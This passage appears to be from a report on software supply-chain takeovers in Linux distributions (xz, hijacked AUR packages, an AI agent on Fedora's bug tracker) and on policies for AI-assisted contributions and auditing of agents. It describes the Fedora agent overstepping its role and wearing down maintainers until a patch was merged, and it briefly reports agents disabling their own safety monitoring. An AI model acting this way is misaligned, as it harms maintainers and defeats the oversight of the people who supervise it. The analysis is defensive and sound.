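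The target was the remote-login program OpenSSH. It doesn't need xz, but Debian, Fedora and some others had modified its server to report its status to systemd, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Once loaded, the malicious code in liblzma replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check keys, so reviewing OpenSSH's source code would not have revealed the attack. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands as root without having an account on the machine.

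Tan was a legitimate maintainer and signed the releases with a valid key. The distributions' packagers checked that they had the official source, built it and signed the result. Tan also encouraged Fedora to adopt the new version. The backdoored packages reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development versions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

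### Half a second at login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in speed on a machine running Debian unstable. He noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, even when they failed immediately because the username was wrong. An attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He also remembered odd memory warnings in his database tests a few weeks earlier, after a package update. Tan had known about such warnings and changed the code in version 5.6.1 to stop them.

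Freund traced the delay to liblzma and then to the hidden code. He told Debian's security team on 28 March and published his findings the next day, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Distributions reverted to older versions within hours, and GitHub suspended the accounts of both Tan and Collin. Collin regained control and released a clean version at the end of May. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

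Freund found the backdoor during an experiment, not a review of xz. Without that experiment, the backdoor could well have reached the next stable releases of several distributions. The slow route from unstable to stable protected most servers, but only because it gave someone time to find the problem by chance.

As with Debian's weak keys, reproducible builds wouldn't have exposed the backdoor if everyone had started from Tan's source archive. Building from the public repository would have given a different result, because the repository lacked the script that activated the backdoor. A distribution can therefore compare a privileged agent's source archive with its public repository, mostly automatically, and ask upstream to explain every difference.

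### Adopting orphaned packages in the AUR

Tan spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust. In the AUR, an attacker could take over an abandoned package by registering an account and adopting it. No one had to approve the adoption, and existing users got the new maintainer's next update.

This weakness was well known. *Malware found in the Arch Linux AUR repository* (Corbet, 2018) reports that a user called xeactor altered an orphaned package for Adobe's PDF reader so that its build script downloaded another script from the internet and ran it.

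The attack in June 2026 was much bigger. *Atomic Arch* (Coughlan, 2026) reports that between 9 and 17 June, someone adopted more than 1,900 orphaned packages and made them fetch a program that steals credentials. Many of these orphans were dependencies of packages that people still used, so a user could install the malware without having heard of the package it came in.

Building an AUR package runs its build script on the user's machine, normally with the user's privileges, and installing it can run another script as root. According to The Hacker News' *Over 400 Arch Linux AUR Packages Hijacked to Deploy Infostealer* (2026), the malware looked for developers' secrets and, if it had root, could load a component that hid it from the user. The attack didn't affect the packages in Arch's official repositories, which Arch's own packagers maintain.

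Users noticed the suspicious changes, and on 11 June an Arch developer opened a mailing list thread for reports. The next day, Campbell Jones posted Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident*, which warned that users might not be able to create accounts, adopt packages or send updates while staff removed the malicious changes. It's FOSS counted two more waves of attacks after developers thought they had finished cleaning up.

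Arch closed registration for new accounts on 16 June, which finally brought the attack under control, according to FOSS Force's *New Attack Puts Arch’s AUR Into Lockdown… Again* (2026). Arch reopened registration on 13 July with minor restrictions. FOSS Force quotes LWN's Joe Brockmeier, who called them "apparently ineffective".

getcommit.dev's *1,579 AUR Packages Were Taken Over Through the Adoption Process* (2026) makes the useful point that users' trust was attached to the package, while the new maintainer didn't have to earn any. The attackers didn't need to steal a password or find a flaw in the AUR's software. They used the adoption process as Arch had designed it.

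### Why the counts differ

Reports of the June attack put the number of affected packages anywhere from 400 to 2,000, partly because of when each count was made. getcommit.dev reports 400 on the morning of 12 June and 1,579 by that evening, and The Hacker News warned that its list of more than 400 was still growing.

People also counted different things. FOSS Force's figure of more than 1,500 refers to infected packages that Arch found and removed, whereas Coughlan counted adoptions over nine days. These numbers can differ because an attacker could adopt a package and lose the account before adding any malware. Some counts cover only the first wave. Fikar's *V AUR se objevily ruské nadávky* puts the total at up to 2,000 and describes a separate incident in which about 70 packages printed abusive Russian spam in the terminal. A script that used AI found those packages, which don't belong in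 the malware count.

During the clean-up, Arch removed malicious changes from the packages' recorded histories, so users couldn't check whether a package had been malicious by looking through its past versions. Specialist (2026), in *multiple malicious AUR updates*, asked for an official list for this reason. Removing the changes protected people who might have built an old version, but Arch could have published the names and dates at the same time. "More than 1,500" is a reasonable figure for the June attack, but it doesn't measure how many machines ran the malware.

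### The July wave and the rules since

The next wave began on 29 July with openconnect-sso, a tool for logging in to company networks. *Arch Linux вновь атакуют через AUR, а проект покинул разработчик Foxboron* (unclestephen, 2026) summarises an independent analysis of the malware. A first program checked whether it was in a virtual machine, a sandbox or an automated build system. It then set itself to restart after a reboot and connected to the Tor anonymity network under the name "dbus-daemon", which looks like a normal part of Linux. A second program stole browser passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and keys for AI services, gave the attacker remote control, and tried to spread to other machines over SSH.

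A reviewer who tests an agent's package on a virtual machine may miss malware that checks for virtual machines and stays inactive on them. Reading the build script, or repeating part of the test on a spare physical computer, would give a better chance of finding it.

Arch suspended package adoption on 30 July. The attackers had continued their takeovers from new accounts after Arch banned the old ones, according to Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers*. Smith reported in *Arch Freezes AUR Pushes After Malware Wave* that Arch then stopped all updates from ordinary maintainers on 1 August. Downloads still worked. Arch's own staff could still update packages, and at least one ordinary user could do so again by 11 August, according to posts in *Persistent AUR SSH maintenance error* (2026).

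It is less clear what has changed permanently. Linux Adictos' *Arch Linux strengthens AUR security with new restrictions* reports that Arch cut the time before a package counts as orphaned from 90 days to 30, so that legitimate maintainers could take over sooner. This seems to be the only report of the change, and its figures don't match Arch's earlier rules. Under ArchWiki's *Package Maintainer guidelines* as of October 2025, staff could accept a request to orphan a package 14 days after it was filed if the maintainer hadn't updated the package or commented in that time.

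A time limit helps establish that the old maintainer has gone, but it doesn't show whether their replacement is trustworthy. A shorter limit could help attackers by making more packages available to take over, unless somebody reviews adoptions.

Arch users have suggested several ways to do that. In the mailing list thread *Proposal*, David Rankin suggested holding a new user's first few changes, perhaps ten, until a person had reviewed them. Another participant wanted adoption to require a request, as orphaning a package already does. Zarić, in *[Proposal] Securing orphaned AUR packages and maintainer voting*, proposed locking every orphaned package until active maintainers agreed to unlock it for its new owner. Arch hasn't announced adopting any of these proposals.

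Others thought that too much control would defeat the purpose of the AUR. seth (2026), in *How (and not) to fix the AUR*, argued that if trusted users had to vet and sign some 100,000 packages, it would be easier for them to create the packages themselves. He suggested planting decoy orphaned packages as an early warning. Nobody has a good reason to adopt a decoy, so any account that adopted one would immediately attract attention. A careful attacker could avoid the decoys by choosing only packages with a real history, but the June attackers adopted so many packages that they would probably have picked up a few decoys.

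Some of the protection has moved to users' tools. Linuxiac's *Paru 2.2.1 AUR Helper Adds Security Improvements and Bug Fixes* (2026) describes a November update that makes it safer to review build scripts in Paru, a program for installing AUR packages. This helps people who can read a build script, but not beginners.

In mid-November, the AUR listed 117,658 packages, of which 14,119 (12%) were orphans, according to Arch Linux. Locking each orphan until someone applies to take it over would require far less checking than vetting the whole collection, and people could still install the existing versions. This seems the best of the proposals, although it wouldn't stop an attacker who steals an active maintainer's account.

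### An agent in a Fedora contributor's account

Nathan Giovannini had used Fedora's bug tracker, Bugzilla, since at least 2016 and had taken part in Fedora discussions since at least 2018. He wasn't especially active, but nobody had reason to doubt his account. On 7 April 2026, the account changed the severity and priority of a bug without explanation. Starting on 12 May, it assigned bugs to itself dozens of times over two weeks.

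In Fedora, the person assigned to a bug should be someone who can fix the package, but Giovannini maintained none of the packages involved. The account also closed bugs as soon as it proposed a fix upstream, before any fix reached Fedora's users. In some replies, it only repeated what the reporter had written. In another, it confidently attributed a fault to the firmware and recommended installing a driver, advice that Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality team considered difficult and potentially harmful.

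Related accounts on GitHub sent code to upstream projects. One proposed a change to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora, and described it as a fix for a failed installation. The change would copy the kernel option split_lock_detect from the installer to the installed system, though the option had no apparent connection to the bug. When a maintainer objected, the account replied with long AI-generated justifications until, in Williamson's words, they "overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Anaconda 45.5, released on 26 May, included two of the account's changes.

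Williamson wrote to Giovannini the next day and copied Fedora's developer and testing lists. *The Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI* credits Yanko Kaneti with spotting the activity first. Williamson assumed at this stage that Giovannini was running an AI system that needed closer supervision. He asked Giovannini to stop it from assigning bugs, changing their status or making confident recommendations unless a person had reviewed its work.

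Later that day, Giovannini replied that someone had compromised his credentials and that the AI system wasn't his. Kevin Fenzi, who works on Fedora's infrastructure, removed the account from its groups so that it could no longer reassign or close bugs. Williamson checked everything the account had done on Bugzilla that year and warned the upstream projects. By 28 May, the Anaconda team had reversed the changes, and team member Martin Kolman suggested withdrawing version 45.5 as a precaution.

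The changes appear to have been harmless. A developer who looked at the kernel's code found that the value was already the default, and couldn't tell where the claim about preventing a crash came from. Williamson said nothing he had found looked "outright malicious". Still, a wrong change to the program that installs the operating system had passed review, and it stayed there until someone became suspicious for a different reason.

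Kolman explained why the review had failed. The Anaconda team had spent a lot of time on what "initially looked like a new eager contributor". The contributor's replies were a bit odd but plausible, and they addressed the team's questions. Giovannini's reputation helped the agent on Bugzilla, where his old account could close other people's bugs, but it seems to have played little part in Anaconda, where the agent got its code accepted by being persistent.

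### Three readings of the Fedora case

It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the account as hijacked. This fits Giovannini's own explanation and the gap between his earlier activity and what began in April. But the explanation came in emails that Williamson also found suspicious. They didn't read like Giovannini's earlier messages and had different technical headers. They listed an hour-old GitHub account as his official one and introduced the made-up word "NATCIOS" to mark anything he had personally verified, but anyone who had read the public message could have used the word too.

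Williamson saw three possibilities. Giovannini might have lost control of his accounts and recovered them, he might have been running the agent all along, or an attacker might still have been writing in his name. Williamson said he didn't know which was true and apologised for raising the second.

An unsupervised agent explains the behaviour quite well. Someone could have told it to fix Fedora bugs and left it running, and it would then have claimed bugs, proposed changes and defended them without understanding what the statuses meant. We can't tell from this who started it, because a thief could leave an agent running on a stolen account as easily as the owner could.

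The argument that this was deliberate trust-building is based on the targets and the method. In addition to the changes to Anaconda, a related account sent changes to openSUSE's command-line tool for building packages and to lxqt-policykit, which displays polkit's password window on the LXQt desktop. An attacker would value all three. Kolman wrote that the preparation for an attack like the one on xz "might really look very similar", but added that he wasn't saying this was one.

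However, Tan was careful to be useful and avoid attention, whereas the Fedora agent closed strangers' bugs and annoyed the people who could investigate it. It also worked on less sensitive projects than Tan did. On the available evidence, a badly supervised agent seems more likely than a planned backdoor, though a clumsy attacker could have been testing how far an agent would get. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) calls the motive "still a mystery". GitHub has disabled the agent's main account, so it is hard to reconstruct everything the agent did.

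The case revived an argument about two-factor authentication, which requires a code or device as well as a password. Fedora recommends but doesn't require it for "provenpackagers", contributors who can change almost any package. Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, wanted to make it compulsory for all contributors. Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME developer, agreed with the aim but said that Fedora's login tools weren't ready. Williamson thought Fedora should require it for provenpackagers even if the experience was bad.

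He is probably right, because a stolen packager's account could send malware to users almost directly. But requiring a second factor might not have helped here. Fabio Valentini pointed out that the agent acted on Bugzilla and GitHub, whose accounts are separate from Fedora's. And if Giovannini was running the agent, he could have supplied the second factor himself. Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions makes a person responsible for such work, but here nobody could be sure who that person was.

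### The takeovers side by side

| | xz | AUR | Fedora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose trust the takeover used | Jia Tan's own, built up over two years, and Collin's when he shared control | Users' existing trust in the abandoned packages | Giovannini's on Bugzilla. On Anaconda, the patience reviewers show a newcomer. |
| What passed | A genuine maintainer's signature, then each distribution's build and signature | Adoption by any registered account | Code review, after the maintainer gave in |
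| How someone noticed | Freund investigated slow logins | Users reported suspicious changes | Developers noticed the account's strange handling of bugs |
| Time to notice | About 33 days from the first bad release | About two days in June and one in July | 50 days from the first odd change, but one day from the Anaconda release |
| Response | Distributions restored older versions and Collin removed the backdoor | Arch removed malicious changes, closed registration, and later suspended adoption and updates | Fedora removed the account's permissions and the Anaconda team reversed its changes |

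The two-day delay would have stopped the bad Amazon Q and Nx releases and helped some AUR users and anyone about to use Anaconda 45.5, but it would have made no difference to xz.

### If the package had been an agent with root access

The xz backdoor gave an attacker root access, but only on machines with an SSH server the attacker could reach, which most home laptops don't have. A backdoor in an agent with root access could be worse, because the agent normally contacts its model's provider over the internet, and the backdoor could receive commands the same way from behind the user's firewall. It would also be harder to notice. Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing an extra half-second delay in logins, but an agent may take 40 seconds to answer, so nobody would be suspicious of one more second.

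As a trusted maintainer of the agent, an attacker in Tan's position could add bad forum advice, such as disabling a security module, to a skill. They might not need to hide code in test files. If someone complained, the attacker could apologise for the mistake, and reviewers would struggle to prove the change was deliberate.

Keeping the agent in a sandbox and giving root only to a small helper would limit the damage in both cases. The helper should use as few libraries as possible, since xz got into OpenSSH through a library used only to report the server's status. Two people should approve any change to the helper or to the agent's instructions, at least one of them from outside the upstream project. Tan could have approved their own work as an upstream maintainer, but not on Debian's behalf.

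In an AUR-style takeover, the attacker's first update would reach every existing user of the agent. If the agent already ran as root, the malware could hide itself immediately, and the attacker could also steal the agent's saved credentials. A sandbox might not help, because installation scripts run outside it.

Treating a change of maintainer as if the package were new gives better protection. Debian is safer than the AUR here because a newcomer without upload rights needs an existing developer to sign the upload. But an adopted package keeps its name, so it doesn't normally go back through the NEW queue. For a privileged agent, the archive should hold the new maintainer's first update until someone has repeated the original review. If nobody has time to do that, the archive should keep the old version and disable the agent once that version has a known security flaw.

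The Fedora agent's change to Anaconda was a small addition to a configuration file. A similar line in an agent's package could add "stop the firewall" to the actions its helper performs without a password. openSUSE's checksum rule would catch this if the line were in an approved polkit or D-Bus file. An engineer who hadn't been involved in the week's argument with the contributor would then do the second review. A distribution should protect an agent's own permission files in the same way, since openSUSE's list may not cover them.

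Anaconda's maintainers could also have asked for a test that reproduced the failed installation. If the installation still failed after the change, they could have closed the request without answering another message.

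## Deciding who answers for AI-assisted contributions and agent actions

When an agent used Nathan Giovannini's account, Fedora already had a rule making contributors responsible for AI-assisted work, but nobody could establish who had been running the agent. Distributions also have trouble deciding who is responsible when an agent damages a user's machine, because the user, the distribution, the agent's developer and the model's provider may all have contributed. Projects have written far more rules about contributions than about damage caused by agents.

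### Debian's 2026 vote

In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on a general resolution about contributions made with large language models (LLMs). Of the 1,045 eligible developers, 425 voted. The ballot had eight proposals and a ninth option, "none of the above".

Voters ranked the options, and Debian compared every pair to see which option more voters preferred. The last column below compares each proposal with "none of the above".

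| Proposal | Treatment of AI-assisted contributions | Disclosure of AI use | For and against |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | Ban them in Debian's Social Contract | Not applicable | 144–257 |
| B | Allow them under listed conditions | Expected when AI did a significant part | 267–139 |
| C | Reject them as far as practical, and have people write all messages to other people | Required | 176–230 |
| D | Accept them for Debian's own work, without endorsing AI | Expected | 259–146 |
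| E | Hold them to the same standards as other work | Encouraged | 281–126 |
| F | Allow them, but encourage people to avoid AI where practical | Encouraged | 276–133 |
| G | Ban AI output, but let contributors use AI for research and analysis | Not addressed | 213–192 |
| H | Discourage AI because of its effect on the climate | Appreciated | 225–176 |

Proposal E, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat every other option. Its closest result was against Proposal B, which it beat by 203 votes to 148, according to Debian's official tally (2026). The remaining 74 voters expressed no preference between the two.

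The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's founding promise to its users and to free software. It would have failed even without that requirement, since it didn't get a simple majority.

Proposal G, the milder ban, beat "none of the above" but lost to E by 251 to 139. Given the totals for E and G, at least 69 voters must have ranked both above "none of the above". Those voters apparently preferred either answer to leaving the question open, even though G would have banned what E allowed.

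Even the ban did not cover AI-related software or upstream projects that use LLMs, so a maintainer could still have packaged an agent for users, as long as they did the packaging without AI.

### What the winning text asks of contributors

Under the winning text, contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work, and change it where necessary, before it goes into Debian. Whoever submits the work is responsible for its quality and legal status. Contributors also must not share passwords, private messages or unpublished security reports with outside AI services without explicit permission.

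Anyone planning automated changes that affect many packages or people should discuss them with the project first. A human must oversee the process and remain accountable for what it does. These rules are the most relevant to an agent that files bugs or sends patches.

Disclosure of AI use is only encouraged, so a maintainer can't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the patch. Under Proposal B, contributors would have been told to disclose substantial AI use where the intended readers could see it.

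The text states Debian's position and adds no penalties. Debian can change the position without another general resolution. Raphaël Hertzog, a Debian developer since 1998, called it "basically the statu-quo" in *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026). His description seems right for individual patches, because Debian already held people responsible for their uploads.

Hertzog also wanted each maintainer or team to be free to refuse AI-assisted work in their own packages. Proposal C would have required everyone to respect such refusals, and Proposal F would have left maintainers free to refuse. The winning text doesn't cover refusals, so a contributor and a maintainer could each reasonably think that Debian's policy supported them.

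### The case for a ban, and the replies

Matthias Geiger's proposal for the ban began with copyright. Debian doesn't accept software from people if its licence is unclear, and Geiger saw no reason to exempt software from a model. Under the winning text, which leaves the legal questions open, contributors are asked to avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify". That request is a weak answer to his concern, since contributors normally can't search a model's training data to see whether the model has reproduced someone else's code.

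However, the ban would have solved only a small part of the problem. It covered packaging, translations and Debian's own tools, but most of the code in the archive comes from upstream projects, whose developers could have kept using AI.

The ban's supporters also thought that AI would produce bad packages. Debian's packaging methods have changed, and a model may mix old and new ones. An experienced maintainer might notice, but a newcomer wouldn't know how to fix the result. The winning text addresses this by requiring contributors to understand what they submit. That requirement works for people who can tell when they don't understand something, which is hard for beginners.

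Supporters also worried that newcomers who rely on a model put extra work on reviewers and don't learn enough to replace them later. Proposal G made a similar argument about fairness, pointing out that the person who uses the AI often isn't the one who handles the extra work.

Hertzog expected the opposite effect on newcomers. He thought LLMs would help some of the next generation learn packaging, and that refusing the tools would make it harder to attract contributors. He also knew of people in Debian who would probably stop contributing under a ban. Debian could test both sides' predictions in a few years by checking how many newcomers who use AI become maintainers.

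The ethical objections were more about AI companies than code. Geiger wrote that the companies' scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk, had made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable. In Debian's mailing list discussion, a developer named Matthew added that the companies were encouraging people to depend on their tools so that users would be stuck when prices rose. He wanted Debian to take a public stand and urge other projects to do the same.

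Hertzog sympathised with much of this and said he would make LLMs disappear if he had a magic wand. But he doubted that a statement from Debian would influence policymakers and gave more weight to answering the practical question. He ranked B and D first and placed the eventual winner below F and H because it didn't acknowledge the concerns.

Geiger accepted that the ban could be difficult to enforce and described it as a statement of intent that members would follow in good faith. The winning text also depends on good faith, because nobody can check whether a contributor understood a patch. A ban would at least have changed what honest people did, although it would also have driven some of them away.

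At least one Debian developer, Antoine Le Gonidec, resigned over the result, according to It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*. He had seconded four of the proposals, including the ban.

### Fedora, Gentoo and the Linux kernel

Fedora's policy is stricter about disclosure. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) requires contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of their work comes from a tool unchanged. The contributor always counts as the author and is fully accountable. Reviewers may use AI for advice but can't let it make the final decision on anything that requires judgement.

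The policy doesn't cover large-scale initiatives, which need a separate discussion with the Fedora Council. The drafters left these out deliberately, according to an explanation in the thread on the *Council Policy Proposal*, because they wanted to assess fully automated systems by different criteria.

The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024. Its Council approved the ban unanimously (Górny, 2024), but can revisit it if someone makes a case for a tool that avoids the copyright, quality and ethical problems. heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* quotes Górny's concern that LLMs are good at "producing plausible-looking nonsense". He thought they could help people who knew what they were doing, but didn't trust every contributor to use them that way.

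The upstream Linux kernel's rules on AI-assisted contributions matter to every distribution that ships the kernel. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces them to a discussion at the 2025 Maintainers Summit. With Linux 7.0, the project started asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches made with AI. An earlier version of the kernel documentation asked for the name of the tool and the version of the model.

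Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording so much detail. It would help developers find the code that might be affected if a court ruling went against one model, or if a model turned out to introduce a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet wasn't sure the records would ever be useful for either purpose.

Other developers thought the tags mainly gave AI companies free advertising. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated for comment a patch that would have shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". By then, at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches. In another message on the kernel mailing list, a developer said the project couldn't enforce disclosure because people can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

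By October, the proposal was to drop the tag completely. Kernel developer Sasha Levin found it on about 10% of the 18,533 changes he counted for Linux 7.3, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Laurent Pinchart replied that clear expectations are still necessary even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, rejected rules against particular tools and said developers should understand what they are doing.

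The tag was gone by early November. The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, still allows only humans to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. An AI assistant may find a bug and write a fix, but it "must never send anything itself". For anything nontrivial, it should also try to write a reproducer, a small test that demonstrates the bug.

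Contributors should still be open about their tools. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests naming the tools, explaining which parts they produced, and including the prompts if a few prompts generated most of the code. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), developers discussed putting this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches.

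This tells reviewers what they need to know, but someone investigating a flaw five years later might have to search old emails. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect. That is a loss, but the tag wouldn't have prevented it. If most AI-assisted changes had no tag, a search for tagged changes would have missed them and might have given investigators false confidence.

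### What these rules do about stolen accounts and unsupervised agents

A malicious contributor who writes code by hand breaks none of these AI rules. Jia Tan clearly understood and tested the xz backdoor, so Tan would have met Debian's expectations about competence but not honesty. Debian would need to catch someone like Tan through access controls and code review. A disclosure rule wouldn't help, because a person hiding a backdoor can also lie about using AI.

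An agent working without supervision would break all four projects' rules, although in different ways:

- In Debian, it would lack a person who understood each change. If it acted on dozens of packages, it would also need prior discussion and human oversight.
- In Fedora, it would have no accountable contributor. If it hid its use of AI, it would usually break the disclosure rule as well.
- In Gentoo, any content it contributed would be forbidden.
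- In the kernel, it would break the rule against sending anything itself. It could also add a person's name to the "Signed-off-by" line, which is only text.

None of these rules would have revealed the agent. Fedora's developers noticed it because the account behaved strangely, and developers at the other three projects would probably have had to notice it the same way. Gentoo might have had a slight advantage, since its reviewers could reject obvious AI text without first judging the code's quality.

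The rules are more useful once someone is suspicious of a submission. Kernel maintainers may reject one without detailed review if the sender can't explain and defend it. That might not have helped Anaconda's team, because the agent always had another reply. A better test is to ask for a reproducer, meaning steps or code that trigger the bug.

Projects could also require automated contributors to use their own labelled accounts, with a named operator and limited permissions. Administrators could then suspend an agent without locking out its operator. Someone using a stolen personal account would ignore this rule, but if legitimate agents had separate accounts, a personal account that suddenly changed 40 bugs in a day would be easier to spot. The bug tracker could hold further changes until a person confirmed them, preferably through a contact address the project already had on file.

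### Making an agent's actions traceable

A separate account is just as useful on the user's machine. If an agent runs as the logged-in user, the system records its commands as the user's, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent or the user deleted a file.

If the distribution creates a separate account for the agent, such as "desktop-agent", each process the agent starts has that account's ID. The system can then log the programs the agent runs, and the privileged helper can identify which requests came from it. The agent also loses automatic access to the user's private files, so the user has to share the folders it needs. This makes setup less convenient, but that is a reasonable trade-off for being able to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

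The account shows who acted, but not why. For each change, the distribution should also record the user's request, the exact command, the approval and the result, all under a shared number so that an investigator can connect them. The record should include the agent and model versions and link to any log or web page the agent read before choosing the command. Without those links, a command prompted by a planted instruction would appear to originate with the model.

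Programs other than the agent should record what happened, because the agent might misreport its actions if the model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. The interface where the user types should record the request before it reaches the model, and the privileged helper should record the command and its result. The agent can add its own explanation, but the record should label it as the agent's account.

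The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its logs. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A distribution therefore shouldn't rely on telling the agent to leave its logs alone.

If an agent has its own ordinary account, file permissions may be enough to protect the log of its actions. A separate service accepts new entries and gives the agent no way to change old ones. This protection fails if the agent gets root.

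An office can send each log entry straight to another computer that accepts additions but not deletions. At home, a chain of hashes is cheaper. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing entry 40 would also change the hashes of every later entry. An agent with root could recalculate the whole chain, so the machine needs to regularly send the latest hash to another device, such as the user's phone, which doesn't have to store the entries themselves.

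systemd's log service has a related feature called sealing, which makes later changes to sealed entries detectable if the user keeps a verification key on another device. By default, it changes the sealing key every 15 minutes, so an intruder with root could still alter the most recent entries unnoticed. Neither method can recover a log that somebody has deleted.

A record like this contains private requests, file names and sometimes passwords typed into commands. It should stay on the user's machine, except for any backup the user or employer chooses, and the distribution should delete old entries after a set period. When the user reports a fault, a tool can collect the relevant entries, remove obvious secrets and show the user what it will send.

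The agent normally shouldn't read the record either, because it could encounter the same planted instruction again.

### An agent stops a laptop from starting

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a backup drive available every time the laptop starts. The agent looks up the drive's identifier, a string of letters and digits, and proposes a new line in /etc/fstab, the file that lists which drives Linux should attach at startup, but the model copies one character of the identifier wrong. The user approves a window labeled "Connect backup drive at startup", and the helper adds the line.

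Nothing seems wrong until the user restarts the laptop six days later. Linux waits, normally for 90 seconds, for a drive that doesn't exist, and then stops in emergency mode. On many desktop installations, root has no password, so the user can't log in to repair the file. Maintainers who stop a distribution's agent from editing boot settings could easily overlook this file, because it is mostly a list of drives.

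The user borrows another computer and writes on the distribution's forum that an update has broken the laptop, because there was an update that morning and the user has forgotten about the backup drive. A volunteer finds the bad line and explains how to remove it from a rescue disk. The laptop works again, and everyone assumes the user made a typing mistake. If nobody asks where the line came from, the forum thread ends there and the next user has the same problem.

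Now suppose the user does remember the agent. The package's maintainer tries the same request 20 times, and the model copies the identifier correctly every time. The package matches its source and the helper carried out the instruction it received, so the maintainer sends the report upstream.

The upstream developer replies that the program passed on the model's command and that the user approved it. The distribution has replaced upstream's approval window, so the developer asks whether the fault occurs in the original version. The question is sensible, but the user doesn't know how to answer it.

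The model's provider needs to know which request produced the mistake, but the user has no request number. The provider may have changed the model since then, and its terms probably warn customers to check the output. With a local model, there might be no support desk to contact. The report comes back to the user, who clicked "Allow" but had no realistic way to notice one wrong character in an identifier that the window didn't show.

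Each of these replies is partly correct. The model made the copying error, the upstream program didn't compare the command with the tool's earlier output, the distribution's helper didn't check that the drive existed, and the user approved the change. No one takes responsibility because each party passes the report on after examining only its own part, not how the parts work together.

A complete record would have made the fault much easier to trace:

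| Part of the record | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Make my backup drive available every time I start the laptop" | The window where the user typed it |
| Evidence | The system lists a drive whose identifier ends in 4e7b | The tool that listed the drives |
| Command | Add a drive whose identifier ends in 4e1b to /etc/fstab | The privileged helper |
| Approval | The user allowed "Connect backup drive at startup" at 18:42 | The approval service |
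| Result | Line added, old file saved, no check that the drive exists | The privileged helper |

The second and third entries show the copying error, so nobody has to reproduce it. The last two show what the distribution can improve. Its helper could run Linux's existing check for mistakes in this file, reject any line for a missing drive, and mark external drives as optional so that the laptop starts without them. The approval window could also name the drive.

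This record has to be readable from a rescue disk because the user can't start the agent or the normal desktop. The old copy of the file should be available there too.

The distribution should take the lead in a case like this, even though it didn't cause the first error. It chose the helper and the approval window, and its fix would protect users of every model. It should keep the report open until the problem is fixed or another party has explicitly agreed to take it over. Upstream should also add its own check, and the provider should investigate if the model often miscopies identifiers. The user remains responsible for choices they could understand, such as agreeing to connect the drive, but not for a mistake the window didn't show.

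### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. Its requirements depend on a person's or organisation's role.

A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A free product still counts as commercial if the company makes money from it in other ways. Canonical and Red Hat would therefore probably be manufacturers of at least their commercial distributions, including any agent they shipped as part of them.

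Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also check the outside components they use, including open source ones. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. A company that adds a volunteer's helper to its product can't pass these duties on to the volunteer.

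They also have to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident. A malicious prompt in an official release, as at Amazon Q, could qualify as a severe incident. A model's copying mistake that stops one laptop from starting probably wouldn't, because no attacker was involved.

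The act has lighter duties for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They also have some reporting duties, depending on how far they take part in development or run the infrastructure for it. Regulators can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but can't impose these fines on stewards.

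The Omacom Foundation might be a steward because it supports Omarchy. Debian is harder to classify because a steward has to be a legal person, and Debian is an association of volunteers whose money and trademarks are held by separate nonprofits. Whether one of those nonprofits counts as a steward would depend on how much support it provides.

The act mostly doesn't cover unpaid volunteers. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open source products they aren't responsible for, or to open source software that its developers don't supply as part of a commercial activity. Accepting donations doesn't change this if the developers don't intend to make a profit. A volunteer who packages an agent for Debian would therefore normally have no duties under the act, but a company that sold laptops with Debian and that agent installed would.

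The act entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, manufacturers' reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most other duties on 11 December 2027. The article on stewards has no earlier date, so on a plain reading their duties also start in December 2027. A project should check the current consolidated text for amendments before relying on these dates.

### Legal liability and the duty to respond

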